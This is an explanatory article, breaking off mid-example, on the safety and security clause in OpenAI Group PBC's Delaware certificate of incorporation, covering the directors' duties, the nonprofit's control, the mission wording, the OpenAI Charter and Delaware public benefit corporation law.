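# The safety and security clause in OpenAI Group PBC's corporate charter

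## OpenAI Group PBC and the duties of a Delaware board

The safety and security clause in the certificate of incorporation of OpenAI Group PBC, the company that has run OpenAI's business since 28 October 2025, governs what its directors may consider when they decide safety and security questions. Delaware law ordinarily requires the directors of a public benefit corporation to balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of other people and a stated public benefit. According to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI's directors must instead consider only the company's mission on these questions. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems generally smarter than humans, benefits all of humanity.

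OpenAI Group PBC (the Group) is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose certificate of incorporation names a public benefit that its board must weigh alongside stockholders' interests. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints the Group's directors. The safety and security clause came out of a year of negotiation over whether the nonprofit would keep any control over the business.

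### The certificate and the OpenAI Charter

A Delaware corporation comes into existence when its founders file a certificate of incorporation with the state. The certificate must give the company's name, its purpose and the stock it may issue. The Group's certificate is 30 pages long, and the state accepted it at 8:07 a.m. on 28 October 2025, according to *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*, a post on the website of a firm that sets up Delaware companies.

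Delaware's corporation statute also lets founders include provisions in the certificate of incorporation that define, limit or regulate the powers of the directors and stockholders, so long as the provisions do not conflict with state law. Such a provision binds the company, its directors and its stockholders. It takes precedence over the bylaws and board resolutions, and a Delaware court will interpret and enforce it much as it would a contract. It does not bind outsiders, and an ordinary member of the public cannot sue over it.

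The safety and security clause is in OpenAI Group PBC's certificate of incorporation, which lawyers often call a "charter". It is not in the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles that has been on the organisation's website since 2018, covering broadly distributed benefits, long-term safety, technical leadership and cooperative orientation. The most distinctive promise in the OpenAI Charter is that OpenAI will stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. Both documents appear in the memorandum of understanding that the California Attorney General (2025), Rob Bonta, concluded with the nonprofit on 27 October 2025 (the California memorandum). Paragraph 4 provides for the Group to publish the "OpenAI Charter", while paragraph 19 concerns changes to the "PBC Delaware charter", which is the certificate.

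The two also differ in legal force. OpenAI promised the attorneys general that the Group would use the OpenAI Charter's principles to carry out its mission, so dropping them would put it at odds with both officials. But a promise to a regulator does not define what directors owe their company. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out that the promise to stop and assist would have to be in the certificate to bind the Group legally, and it is not. Not For Private Gain is a campaign by a former OpenAI employee, lawyers and AI policy advocates that has followed the restructuring closely.

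### The Foundation, the Group and the committee

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to pay for research and deployment. In the restructuring of October 2025, the nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation and the subsidiary became the Group. (The attorneys general call them "the NFP" and "the PBC".) According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the Group's equity after the restructuring, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

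The Foundation holds 26% of the Group, which would not normally be enough to choose the whole board. Its control comes from a separate class of shares, Class N Common Stock, which carries the sole power to appoint the Group's directors and a power to remove them. Other stockholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, according to Not For Private Gain's reading of the certificate. The Group also needs the Foundation's written approval before it rewrites the article that states its mission, sells material assets, or issues more Class N stock.

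The Foundation's directors owe their duties to the nonprofit, its mission and the public, while the Group's directors owe theirs under the law of public benefit corporations, as the certificate modifies it. Most directors sit on both boards, so a director's legal duties can depend on which role she is acting in.

The Foundation's board has a Safety and Security Committee, and paragraphs 9 to 11 of the California memorandum set out its powers. The committee oversees and reviews the "safety and security processes and practices" of OpenAI and the companies it controls, as they bear on developing and deploying models. That authority comes from a written consent that the nonprofit's board adopted on 15 September 2024. Paragraph 9 adds a contract between the Foundation and the Group, which gives the committee "an effective approval right" over Group actions relating to safety and security. The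 contract is necessary because a committee of one company's board has no inherent power over what another company does, even a subsidiary, so the Group must agree to answer to it. OpenAI has published neither the consent nor the contract.

Under paragraph 11, the committee can require mitigation measures, including halting a model's release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The Foundation must give California's Attorney General advance notice of any material change to this authority.

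The committee's chair must be a Foundation director who does not sit on the Group's board. The chair may attend every meeting of that board and its committees as an observer, and receives everything the Group's directors receive, including material on the safety and security of AI. The chair has no vote on the Group's board and does not owe its stockholders a director's duties. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, was chair when the restructuring closed.

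### What directors owe, and to whom

Delaware law makes a corporation's board responsible for managing it and holds each director to two duties, which the courts have defined case by case.

The duty of care requires directors, when making a decision, to inform themselves of the material facts reasonably available to them, take advice where they need it, and give the matter the attention it calls for. Delaware courts find a breach only where directors were grossly negligent, so a board that studied a question seriously but got the answer wrong has met the duty.

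The duty of loyalty requires a director to put the interests of the corporation and its stockholders ahead of her own, so she may not steer the company into a bad contract with a business she owns. The duty also requires good faith, so a director who knowingly ignores an obligation of the office is disloyal even if she gains nothing by it.

Judges seldom ask whether a board's decision was a good one. Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith, and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. To overcome the presumption, a stockholder has to plead and prove facts showing, for example, that most of the board had a personal stake in the outcome or approved a deal without looking at it. Otherwise the decision stands unless it was so irrational that no proper business purpose could explain it. If the stockholder does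 overcome the presumption, the directors usually have to show that the transaction was entirely fair. Judges say they defer mainly because they are not business people and see events with hindsight, and because directors who had to pay for every failed venture would attempt very few.

If an ordinary software company holds back a product for six months of extra testing and a competitor takes the market in the meantime, a stockholder who sues the directors will probably lose. The directors need only have informed themselves, had no conflict of interest, and believed that a dangerous product would cost the company more than a late one. Ordinary corporate law gives a board a lot of room to be cautious, as long as the caution is ultimately for the stockholders' benefit.

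A Delaware case from 2010, eBay v. Newmark, shows the limits of that discretion. Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster controlled craigslist, the classified advertising site, and ran it largely as a free community service. eBay owned about 28% of the shares and had launched a competing site. The two men adopted several defensive measures, including a plan that would have heavily diluted eBay's stake if eBay bought more stock. They defended the plan as a way to protect the site's public-service culture after their deaths. Chancellor William Chandler of the Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist business court, struck the plan down. He reasoned that because the directors had chosen the for-profit form, they had to promote the company's value for the benefit of its stockholders, and he would not accept a policy that admittedly had a different aim as a valid purpose. He upheld a change to the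 directors' terms that stopped eBay from electing a director on its own.

Directors who can honestly connect a generous policy to long-run value usually win, but Newmark and Buckmaster failed to make that connection. The case is therefore not a command to maximize every dollar of profit, though it is sometimes read that way. A board has more difficulty if it wants to forgo money for the public's sake and cannot say that doing so will increase the company's long-run value. Delaware created the public benefit corporation in 2013 partly for such boards. OpenAI's certificate goes further for decisions about safety and security.

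### From the first plan to the filing

Before the restructuring, OpenAI's for-profit arm was a limited liability company (LLC). Delaware law gives the members of an LLC more freedom to change their managers' duties by contract than it gives a corporation. OpenAI had used that freedom in its operating agreement, which put the company's duty to the mission, and to the principles of the OpenAI Charter, ahead of "any obligation to generate a profit". Turning the LLC into a corporation would end that agreement, and the default duties of a corporate board would apply unless someone wrote a replacement.

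Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened a review on 9 October 2024 after news that OpenAI planned a conversion, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). That December, OpenAI published a plan under which a public benefit corporation would run the business and the nonprofit would hire staff to pursue charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. The nonprofit would not have controlled the company.

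OpenAI gave up that part of the plan on 5 May 2025, when it announced that the nonprofit would continue to control the business and would also become a large shareholder in the new corporation (OpenAI, 2025). Bret Taylor, the board's chair, attributed the decision to conversations with civic leaders and both attorneys general. In the same announcement, OpenAI ended the cap on investors' profits.

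In a letter of 12 May to the two attorneys general, Not For Private Gain (2025) argued that the nonprofit's control of the board was not enough, because the power to choose directors does not change what they owe once in office. If a board balanced interests as the statute requires and concluded that it had to put profit first, the nonprofit could dismiss the directors, but their replacements would face the same facts under the same duty and might feel bound to decide the same way. The letter therefore asked the attorneys general to require that the certificate itself "explicitly and unambiguously" give directors and officers a primary duty to the mission and the OpenAI Charter, with every other interest subordinate. It cited the section of the corporation statute that allows certificates to regulate directors' powers. It also asked for a means of enforcement: either the nonprofit should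 get powers close to those it had over the LLC, or the certificate should set up independent oversight.

The argument is strong, but it assumes that directors feel compelled to choose profit. A balancing duty leaves a board wide discretion, and a nonprofit could appoint directors inclined to use it in the mission's favour. A rule in the certificate adds protection for those directors, who could cite it if stockholders complained.

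The certificate that the Group filed on 28 October met the request only in part, since it has the mission override other interests only on safety and security issues. On those issues the clause is stricter than the letter's proposal, which would have ranked stockholders' interests below the mission. The clause bars directors from considering those interests at all. It is hard to establish whether the letter had any influence because, by the Delaware Department of Justice's account, Jennings had wanted the safety mission to take priority over pecuniary interests since she began her review.

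### The memorandum and the statement

The attorneys general of California and Delaware both had authority over the deal because OpenAI's parent is a charity. California's supervises charitable assets held in the state. Delaware's, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, who her office said are "all of humanity" in this case. Such interventions are rare, and Jennings's spokesman told The Philadelphia Inquirer that they usually concern nonprofit hospitals (*How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company*).

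The California memorandum is a signed agreement in which Bonta's office undertakes not to object to the restructuring, relying on a list of representations by OpenAI about how the new structure will work. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent. Paragraph 8 includes the clause among the representations, describing it as a provision that the certificate "contains", although the Group did not file the certificate until the next day. The memorandum is therefore evidence of what the clause requires, and California could act on it if the description proved false, but under corporate law it is the certificate that binds the Group's directors.

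Jennings's Statement of No Objection (the Delaware statement), dated 28 October, records her decision not to oppose the transaction, subject to commitments that largely match California's. The two texts are almost word for word the same on the clause. Neither attorney general ruled on whether a court would uphold the clause.

### Changes since the restructuring

Not For Private Gain (2026) reported in September 2026 that nobody had amended the certificate since the restructuring and that the Foundation still held its Class N stock. The boards have gained members, however. David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY joined in July, according to *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026). In September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI employee who founded the Alignment Research Center, to its board and to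 the Safety and Security Committee. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was also joining the Group's board, but according to the Foundation's own announcement, which is the better source on its appointments, he is a non-voting observer there.

A stock market listing could change more. OpenAI filed confidential preliminary paperwork for one in June 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). Its president, Greg Brockman, has said he thinks the company will be ready in 2027, according to Sostav's *OpenAI будет готова к выходу на IPO в 2027 году*, which cites Reuters. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's power over the board and the committee's contractual rights would survive the listing.

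## How the charter states the mission

The Group's directors may consider only the mission on safety and security issues, so what the clause requires of them depends on the sentence that states the mission. That sentence is in Article III of the certificate, under the heading "Public Benefit". Delaware holds the certificate as file number 1038155, and DocumentCloud hosts a copy titled "OpenAI PBC articles of incorporation".

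In paragraph 3 of the memorandum, OpenAI told the California Attorney General that the Group's mission would be "identical" to the nonprofit's, as codified in the nonprofit's certificate. In an April 2025 open letter, Not For Private Gain (2025) quoted the purpose in that certificate, as amended on 23 April 2020, as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". If the two missions are identical, this is also the Group's public benefit.

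The Group's charter matches the nonprofit's certificate only on the mission. The certificate also rules out "the private gain of any person", which a company with stockholders could not promise. Paragraph 3 holds the nonprofit to its existing mission only "as of the Recapitalization", so it does not prevent a later change. The Foundation can protect the Group's mission from later changes by refusing amendments to Article III.

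### The parts of the sentence

"Ensure" means "make certain", and no company can make certain how a technology that many companies are developing will affect everyone alive. As an instruction to directors, the word can only mean that they should aim at the outcome and choose the steps they honestly think make it more likely. The goal is still a state of the world, and directors cannot reach it merely by funding research or launching products.

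It is unclear whether the certificate defines "artificial general intelligence". The usual definition, from the OpenAI Charter, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI (2025) relied on it in a letter of 15 May 2025 defending the restructuring to California's Attorney General. The definition is loose because it doesn't specify how to measure "most" or whether "economically valuable work" includes jobs such as plumbing and nursing. A court also can't rely on a settled meaning among experts. Dorff and Whitmer (2025), in *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and its Charitable Purpose*, call AGI a contested concept and point out that experts disagree about its meaning.

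The definition once had direct consequences in contracts. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's intellectual property did not extend to AGI, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Congress in 2023 that the nonprofit alone would govern AGI technologies. According to Not For Private Gain, the restructuring ended both arrangements.

A literal reader could now argue that the mission does not apply until AGI exists. Not For Private Gain reports that Altman said in August 2026 he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year, but many experts may disagree that it is AGI. Under the literal reading, though, directors would have nothing to consider when deciding whether a current model was safe to release, because the clause bars them from considering any interest other than the mission. A court would probably avoid that result by reading the mission to cover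 the development that leads to AGI.

The word "benefits" sets no minimum and gives no method for weighing gains against losses. A model that speeds up drug research may also make it easier to build a biological weapon, and directors have to decide how much added risk the faster research justifies.

The sensible reading of "all of humanity" is humanity taken together, which is close to the phrase OpenAI used when it was founded ("humanity as a whole"). Read literally, the phrase means every living person, and hardly any technology leaves nobody worse off. The word "all" still seems to imply some concern with distribution. If one country or one company's owners captured the gains and everyone else lost out, a director would struggle to say the mission had been achieved.

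The sentence is so broad that it is hard to judge directors against it. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, observe that the goal of benefiting society, unlike profit, is open-ended, so a company cannot reward the people guarding such a mission for achieving it. For the same reason, a court would find few decisions that the mission's wording clearly forbids.

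### Building AGI and ensuring that it benefits people

OpenAI is trying to build AGI, and it sometimes describes that as its mission. Not For Private Gain objects to this description and cites, among other things, an OpenAI job advertisement for a national security sales post. OpenAI once took pride in distinguishing its mission from building AGI. Greg Brockman said on a podcast in 2019 that "the true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI" and that the aim was for AGI to go well for the world.

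The goals of building AGI and ensuring that it benefits people usually lead to the same decisions, because a company at the front of the field has more say over how the technology turns out. They can lead to different decisions when a rival is ahead. Suppose a careful competitor is a year from AGI and OpenAI is a few months behind it. If the board's mission were to build AGI, it would cut testing time and try to overtake. Because its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits people, it would have to ask whether the race itself was making a bad outcome more likely. It might conclude that OpenAI should stop competing and lend the competitor its researchers and computers.

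OpenAI could answer that humanity is better off if OpenAI builds AGI first. The open letter Not For Private Gain accepted that this would be a reason to compete but argued that OpenAI's record did not support it, citing reports of rushed safety tests and a broken promise to give 20% of its computing power to the team working on AGI safety. The letter also anticipated the reply that an American company must beat a Chinese one, and argued that OpenAI could then serve the mission by handing its technology and staff to another American company or to the government. The signatories opposed the restructuring and chose their evidence accordingly. But whatever one thinks of OpenAI's record, they are right that building AGI first serves the mission only if people are better off than if someone else had built it first.

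In 2023 the nonprofit's directors acted as though the company's survival came second when they tried to dismiss Altman, even at the risk of wiping out investors. Fried and Reiter attribute this at least partly to a belief that the mission demanded it. Altman returned, all but one of those directors left the board, and several of the most safety-minded researchers eventually left to start potential competitors. Fried and Reiter conclude that the directors harmed investors and achieved the opposite of their mission.

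The damage to investors is clear, but the conclusion about the mission is less certain. It is based on the view that the mission suffers when safety-minded people leave OpenAI. That follows if the mission is for OpenAI to build AGI safely. If the mission is for AGI to go well, whoever builds it, then whether their leaving hurts the mission depends on what those researchers do at their new companies and on how OpenAI behaves without them.

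### Earlier wordings and the missing "safely"

OpenAI has described its purpose in several ways since 2015, in documents with very different legal weight.

| Date | Document | Purpose | Legal weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Nonprofit's original certificate | Fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology | Bound the nonprofit |
| 2016–2020 | Tax returns | Advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity | Disclosure |
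| 2018 | OpenAI Charter | Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity | Statement of principles |
| 2020 | Nonprofit's amended certificate | Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity | Binds the nonprofit |
| 2021 | Tax return | Build general-purpose AI that benefits humanity | Disclosure |
| 2022 and 2023 | Tax returns | Build general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity" | Disclosure |
| 2023 | Operating agreement of Aestas, LLC | Ensure that safe AGI "is developed and benefits all of humanity" | Contract with investors |
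| 2024 | Tax return | Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity | Disclosure |
| 2025 | Group's certificate | Same as the nonprofit's | Binds the Group |

The original certificate, which OpenAI attached to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for California's charity registry, did not mention AGI. It provided that the technology would benefit the public and that the nonprofit would seek to make it open source "when applicable". Safety appeared only in the registration form, where OpenAI said it wanted to help the world build safe AI.

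The strongest wording on safety was in OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which governed one of the companies in the old for-profit structure and required the AGI itself to be safe. Under the new certificate, directors apply the mission to safety and security issues, but that mission does not include the word "safe".

Most of the public argument has been about the tax returns. American charities file Form 990 every year, which has a box for a brief description of the organization's mission. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023 gave the nonprofit's mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The programmer Simon Willison compared the returns year by year and found that OpenAI added "safely" in the 2022 return, left the text alone in 2023, and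 in 2024 replaced nearly all of it with the single sentence about AGI benefiting all of humanity. OpenAI filed the 2024 return in late 2025, and Alnoor Ebrahim (2026) of Tufts University drew attention to the change.

The deletion had very little legal effect. A tax return reports a charity's purpose to the government but cannot amend it. The nonprofit's certificate had used the shorter sentence since April 2020, so the 2024 return brought the tax form into line with it. The return also replaced "build" with "ensure", which is closer to what Brockman called the true mission.

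The deletion means that someone suing over the mission could not quote the new return for a mention of safety, but they could still cite the old returns to show that OpenAI once understood benefit to include it. OpenAI could cite the new return as evidence that it dropped the word on purpose, or could say that it was only simplifying the wording. These arguments would matter little against the certificate's own text.

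Ebrahim told Fortune (2026) that it will be hard to hold the two boards accountable for safety when neither mission explicitly mentions it. In The Week's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission* (2026), he added that the memorandum does not show whether California's Attorney General knew about the deletion. Whether the Attorney General knew may not have mattered much, since paragraph 3 takes the mission from the nonprofit's certificate, not its tax returns.

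He is right that the word is missing from the mission, though the Group's certificate does deal with safety in the clause. But the clause refers directors back to the mission, where they have to infer a safety requirement from the word "benefits". This is easy for the worst risks, because AGI that killed large numbers of people would not benefit all of humanity on any reading. It is harder for a moderate risk that comes with large gains. If the mission were for AGI to benefit humanity *safely*, a critic could argue that gains from an unsafe release did not count. Under the current wording, directors can weigh the danger against the gains and conclude that the gains are greater.

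The officials who negotiated the deal treated safety as part of the mission. Attorney General Jennings's office referred to "the nonprofit's public safety mission" in its announcement on the state's news site, Delaware News (2025). OpenAI also described the mission as developing safe AGI in its May 2025 letter to California.

### The OpenAI Charter's principles

According to Not For Private Gain, an attorney in Jennings's office told the Financial Times that the Group's commitment to the OpenAI Charter was one of the key concessions. The OpenAI Charter has four principles.

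1. **Broadly distributed benefits.** OpenAI commits to use any influence it has over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all, and to avoid enabling uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". It adds that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and that it will act to minimize conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders.
2. **Long-term safety.** OpenAI commits to do the research that would make AGI safe and to encourage other AI developers to adopt it. The promise to stop and assist belongs here.
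3. **Technical leadership.** OpenAI holds that it has to be at the cutting edge of AI to influence what AGI does to society, because advocacy alone would not be enough.
4. **Cooperative orientation.** OpenAI undertakes to work with other research and policy institutions. It also expects safety and security concerns to reduce how much of its research it publishes.

The third principle gives OpenAI's reason for building AGI, and the second sets a limit on that work. OpenAI says it worries that the last stage of development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". Its promise to stop competing and start assisting applies only to a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to AGI first. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI also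 considers its mission fulfilled if its work helps others achieve safe and beneficial AGI.

OpenAI judges for itself whether each condition has arisen. It can avoid having to keep the promise by deciding that no competitor shares its values, that none is close enough, or that OpenAI itself is ahead. The open letter asked whether OpenAI's position was that other leading AI companies are not aligned with its mission. In its 2026 update, Not For Private Gain still asked what OpenAI had done to prepare to keep the promise, and noted that the company had given little public indication of how it regards the obligation.

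OpenAI has since published another set of principles. According to Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* (2026), a reposted news article, the new document mentions AGI twice, compared with 12 times in the OpenAI Charter, and leaves out the promise to stop and assist. The OpenAI Charter was still on the company's website in September 2026 with the promise intact, so the article overstates the change when it calls it a complete reversal. But the omission makes it harder to believe that OpenAI would act on the promise in a close race.

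Paragraph 4 of the memorandum does not settle whether OpenAI may edit the OpenAI Charter. It refers to the text "as published" at a web address, which could mean the text of October 2025 or whatever the page contains at a given time. A change to the Group's mission requires 21 days' notice to California, but a change to the OpenAI Charter does not. If OpenAI rewrote the principles without announcing it, the Attorney General could object that the Group was no longer publishing the document he had agreed to, but he would first have to notice the change.

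### Whether a court could use the OpenAI Charter

Advocates treat the OpenAI Charter as the guide to what the mission means, and so does OpenAI in practice. A court would need a legal reason to do the same, because the Charter's stop-and-assist promise is not in the certificate of incorporation.

The open letter cites two 2024 Delaware cases, Gunderson v. Trade Desk and Salama v. Simon, for the rule that judges interpreting a certificate apply the plain meaning of its words and consider outside evidence only when the words are ambiguous. A term is ambiguous when it has more than one reasonable meaning. A broad term is not necessarily ambiguous, so a judge might find "benefits" very general and still refuse to consider outside evidence.

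"Artificial general intelligence" is the term in the certificate that a court is most likely to interpret using the OpenAI Charter. It is a technical term without an agreed meaning, and if the certificate does not define it, a court would have good reason to consult the definition that OpenAI has published since 2018. Delaware judges tend to be wary of interpreting investors' documents using private negotiations that the investors never saw, but that objection is weak here because anyone buying the stock could have read the OpenAI Charter.

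If a stockholder claimed that directors had abandoned the mission by slowing down or helping a competitor, the directors could also cite the OpenAI Charter to show OpenAI's longstanding view that others can fulfil the mission. They would not need the OpenAI Charter to make their case, since the mission sentence does not require OpenAI to build anything.

Turning the promise to stop and assist into a duty would be much harder. Not For Private Gain argues that in some circumstances the mission might *require* OpenAI not to compete. That may be right, but the two-year trigger and the commitment to assist a particular kind of competitor go well beyond any reading of "benefits all of humanity". A Delaware judge who enforced them would be adding terms to the certificate that its drafters could have included.

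The Attorney General of California would have an easier time in a dispute over the memorandum. It names the OpenAI Charter and links it to the mission, so a California court would not first have to find an ambiguity. California law also admits outside evidence more readily. Under Pacific Gas & Electric v. Thomas Drayage, a 1968 decision that the open letter cites, judges may consider such evidence whenever it supports a meaning that the words could reasonably bear. OpenAI could still argue that it had promised only to publish its principles and use them, and that using a principle leaves room for judgment about when it applies.

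## The balancing duty that Delaware sets by default

According to the attorneys general, the Group's directors set aside the usual balancing of interests only on safety and security issues. On other decisions, such as subscription prices, borrowing or opening an office abroad, they have the same duty to balance interests as the directors of any other Delaware PBC. That duty comes from the *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter of the Delaware Code, sections 361 to 368 of title 8.

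### The three interests

Under section 361, a PBC remains subject to the rest of Delaware corporation law except where the PBC subchapter adds to or changes it. The directors therefore still owe the duties of care and loyalty, and the business judgment rule still exists. The subchapter changes the purpose for which directors use their powers.

Under section 362, a PBC must aim to produce its public benefit and to operate responsibly and sustainably. The heading of its certificate must state that it is a PBC. A public benefit is a positive effect, "or reduction of negative effects", on people, communities or interests other than stockholders in their capacity as stockholders. The Group's mission easily meets that definition, and so would the narrower aim of making a dangerous technology less dangerous.

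Section 365(a) then requires the board to run the company in a way that balances three interests:

- the stockholders' financial interests;
- the best interests of the people whom the company's conduct materially affects;
- the particular public benefit that the certificate names.

The people materially affected by the Group's conduct would include employees, customers and probably the neighbours of its data centres. A public benefit that covers all of humanity includes these people, but their particular interests can still conflict with it. For example, a small firm that has built its product on an OpenAI model would suffer if OpenAI withdrew the model, even if the withdrawal was good for the world.

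The statute does not define "balances" or "materially affected". It does not assign weights to the interests, rank them or set a minimum for any of them, so a board choosing between a billion dollars of profit and a modest gain for the public has no formula to apply. The word "balances" does seem to rule out a policy of ignoring one interest altogether.

The duty still differs from an ordinary board's, because the interests of workers and the public count for their own sake, not only as a means to long-run stockholder value.

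### What section 365(b) protects

Under the first half of section 365(b), a director owes no duty to anyone "on account of any interest of such person in the public benefit", or because the company's conduct materially affects that person.

The Group's mission is supposed to benefit all of humanity, but being a beneficiary does not entitle anyone to hold its directors to that mission. Although the OpenAI Charter describes OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty" as being to humanity, under section 365(b) the Group's public benefit does not create such a duty for its directors. Other obligations still apply, so a user injured by a product can sue under ordinary injury law, and California can enforce its memorandum.

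The second half of the subsection is a safe harbour, a rule that protects directors from liability if they meet its conditions. It covers any decision that involves the balancing duty, and it treats a director as having met her duties to the stockholders and the corporation if her decision was:

- informed;
- disinterested, meaning that she had no personal stake that conflicts with her role;
- "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

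The double negative in the last condition favours directors, because a decision meets that condition if one sensible person could approve it, even if most would decide differently.

Under Section 367, stockholders can sue over whether directors have met these balancing conditions only if they own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Two percent of the Group was worth about $10 billion at the time of the restructuring, so a listing would lower the threshold to $2 million. Section 366 requires the company to report to stockholders on the public benefit at least every two years but not to publish the report, and Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware's Status* (2020) notes that many other states are stricter.

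### Section 365(c) and the 2020 amendments

The safe harbour protects only disinterested directors, but many directors own stock in their company. Because they gain personally when the board favours profit, a plaintiff could argue that they had a conflict in every balancing decision. Section 365(c) addresses this by providing that owning stock does not by itself create a conflict unless it would in an ordinary corporation. It might, for example, if a director's fund held preferred shares that a proposed sale would pay off in full while the common stockholders got nothing.

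Section 365(c) also limits the consequences for directors who fail to balance. Section 102(b)(7) of the corporation law lets a certificate free directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Section 145 lets a company cover directors' legal costs if they acted in good faith. Under section 365(c), a director without a conflict of interest who fails to balance has not acted disloyally or in bad faith for the purposes of those two sections, "unless the certificate of incorporation so provides". In most PBCs she will therefore pay no damages if the certificate includes the usual protection.

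The exception lets founders make the duty stricter. A certificate could provide that a failure to balance is a breach of loyalty, which would expose directors to damages even if they had nothing to gain. This is the only place where section 365 expressly lets the certificate change what directors face, and it covers the consequences of failing to balance but does not mention changing the balance itself.

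Section 365(c) took this form in July 2020, through the Delaware General Assembly's *Chapter 256*. Directors now have the protection for disinterested failures unless the founders exclude it in the certificate. Under the earlier wording, a certificate "may include" the protection, so directors had it only if the founders had added it. The official synopsis of the bill, the Delaware General Assembly's *HB 341* (2020), describes the part about stock ownership as a clarification.

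The same act extended the 2% threshold to every kind of suit over balancing. It also lowered the stockholder vote for turning an ordinary corporation into a PBC, or the reverse, from two-thirds to a majority. All three changes made the form less burdensome for companies and their directors. The Delaware General Assembly's latest round of amendments, *House Bill 353* (2026), did not change the PBC sections.

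### The first ruling

For 13 years almost no case law explained the balancing duty. In a May 2025 letter to the two attorneys general, Not For Private Gain pointed out that no reported case had enforced a PBC's mission. Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (2026) notes a similar lack of case law on what directors owe stockholders when they sell control of a PBC. Lawyers generally describe Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook's (2026) decision of 29 July in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* as the first to address the duties of a PBC's directors.

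The PBC was MPower Financing, which lends to international students so they can study in the United States. In January 2025 it was short of cash and about to breach the terms of its existing loans. Two investment funds, which already held about a quarter of its stock and nearly $109 million of its debt, offered new money if they could convert the old debt into shares. The conversion would raise their stake to nearly 85%. The final price was $2.25 a share, compared with the $15.50 investors had paid in 2021.

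MPower's board gave the decision to a committee of three directors with no ties to the funds. The committee hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser, who looked for a deal that would dilute the other stockholders less. Stockholders with more than half the shares wrote to object and asked for a vote. The committee approved the deal without a vote, and a group that owned nearly 30% of the common stock sued.

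In an ordinary corporation, the Revlon doctrine, named after a 1986 Delaware decision, would have governed the case. It requires directors who sell control of a company to seek the best price reasonably available, and a court examines whether they did so reasonably. Cook held that directors of a PBC cannot have price as their only goal, because section 365(a) imposes a balancing duty. But a court might still review a sale of control more closely than an everyday decision, and ask whether the balance the directors struck was within the range of reasonableness. Cook did not decide whether it should, because the plaintiffs had failed to get past the safe harbour.

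The plaintiffs had already conceded that the committee members were disinterested, which left two conditions. The statute does not define "informed", so Cook gave the word its ordinary meaning and turned to the duty of care. How careless directors must be to breach that duty depends on how closely the court reviews them, but he found that the plaintiffs would lose either way. Under the lenient test they needed to show gross negligence, and they admitted that they could not. Under the stricter test their complaint was too narrow, because it attacked only the search for a better deal, which concerned just one of the three interests, the stockholders' money.

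On the last condition, Cook held that a decision that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" means waste. Under this old and very demanding test, the company must in effect have received nothing for what it gave. MPower had received the loan it needed, so Cook found no waste and dismissed the claim against the directors. He also dismissed the claim that the funds had helped them breach their duties, because directors within the safe harbour have committed no breach for anyone to assist.

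The waste test suits a deal like MPower's, where a court can compare what each side gave and received. It is harder to apply when a PBC withdraws a profitable product or gives away a discovery to benefit the public, because nobody pays the company in return. A court that counted only money might call such a decision waste and so penalize a PBC for pursuing its purpose. More likely, a court would treat the public benefit as something the company received, but Cook had no reason to consider the question.

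Cook's reasoning on "informed" could also work against a stockholder who cares about the mission. If a challenge to the search for a better price fails because price is only one of the three interests, a challenge to a board's neglect of the mission might fail for the same reason. The better reading is probably that a board can balance an interest it has studied badly, but not one it never looked at. Cook did note that the plaintiffs had not accused the committee of failing to inform itself about the other interests.

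The decision comes from a trial court, and the Delaware Supreme Court may read the statute differently. The case also did not test whether MPower had followed its mission, because the plaintiffs wanted a better deal for themselves and did not claim that the company had failed students. The letter's point about enforcement therefore still held after the ruling.

### Opposite decisions on the same facts

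Suppose two buyers approach a student lender like MPower. One offers $12 a share and plans to stop lending to students from the poorest countries, who default more often. The other offers $10 a share and would keep lending to them. The board asks for a valuation and a study of how each plan would affect students and staff, and no director has a stake in either buyer.

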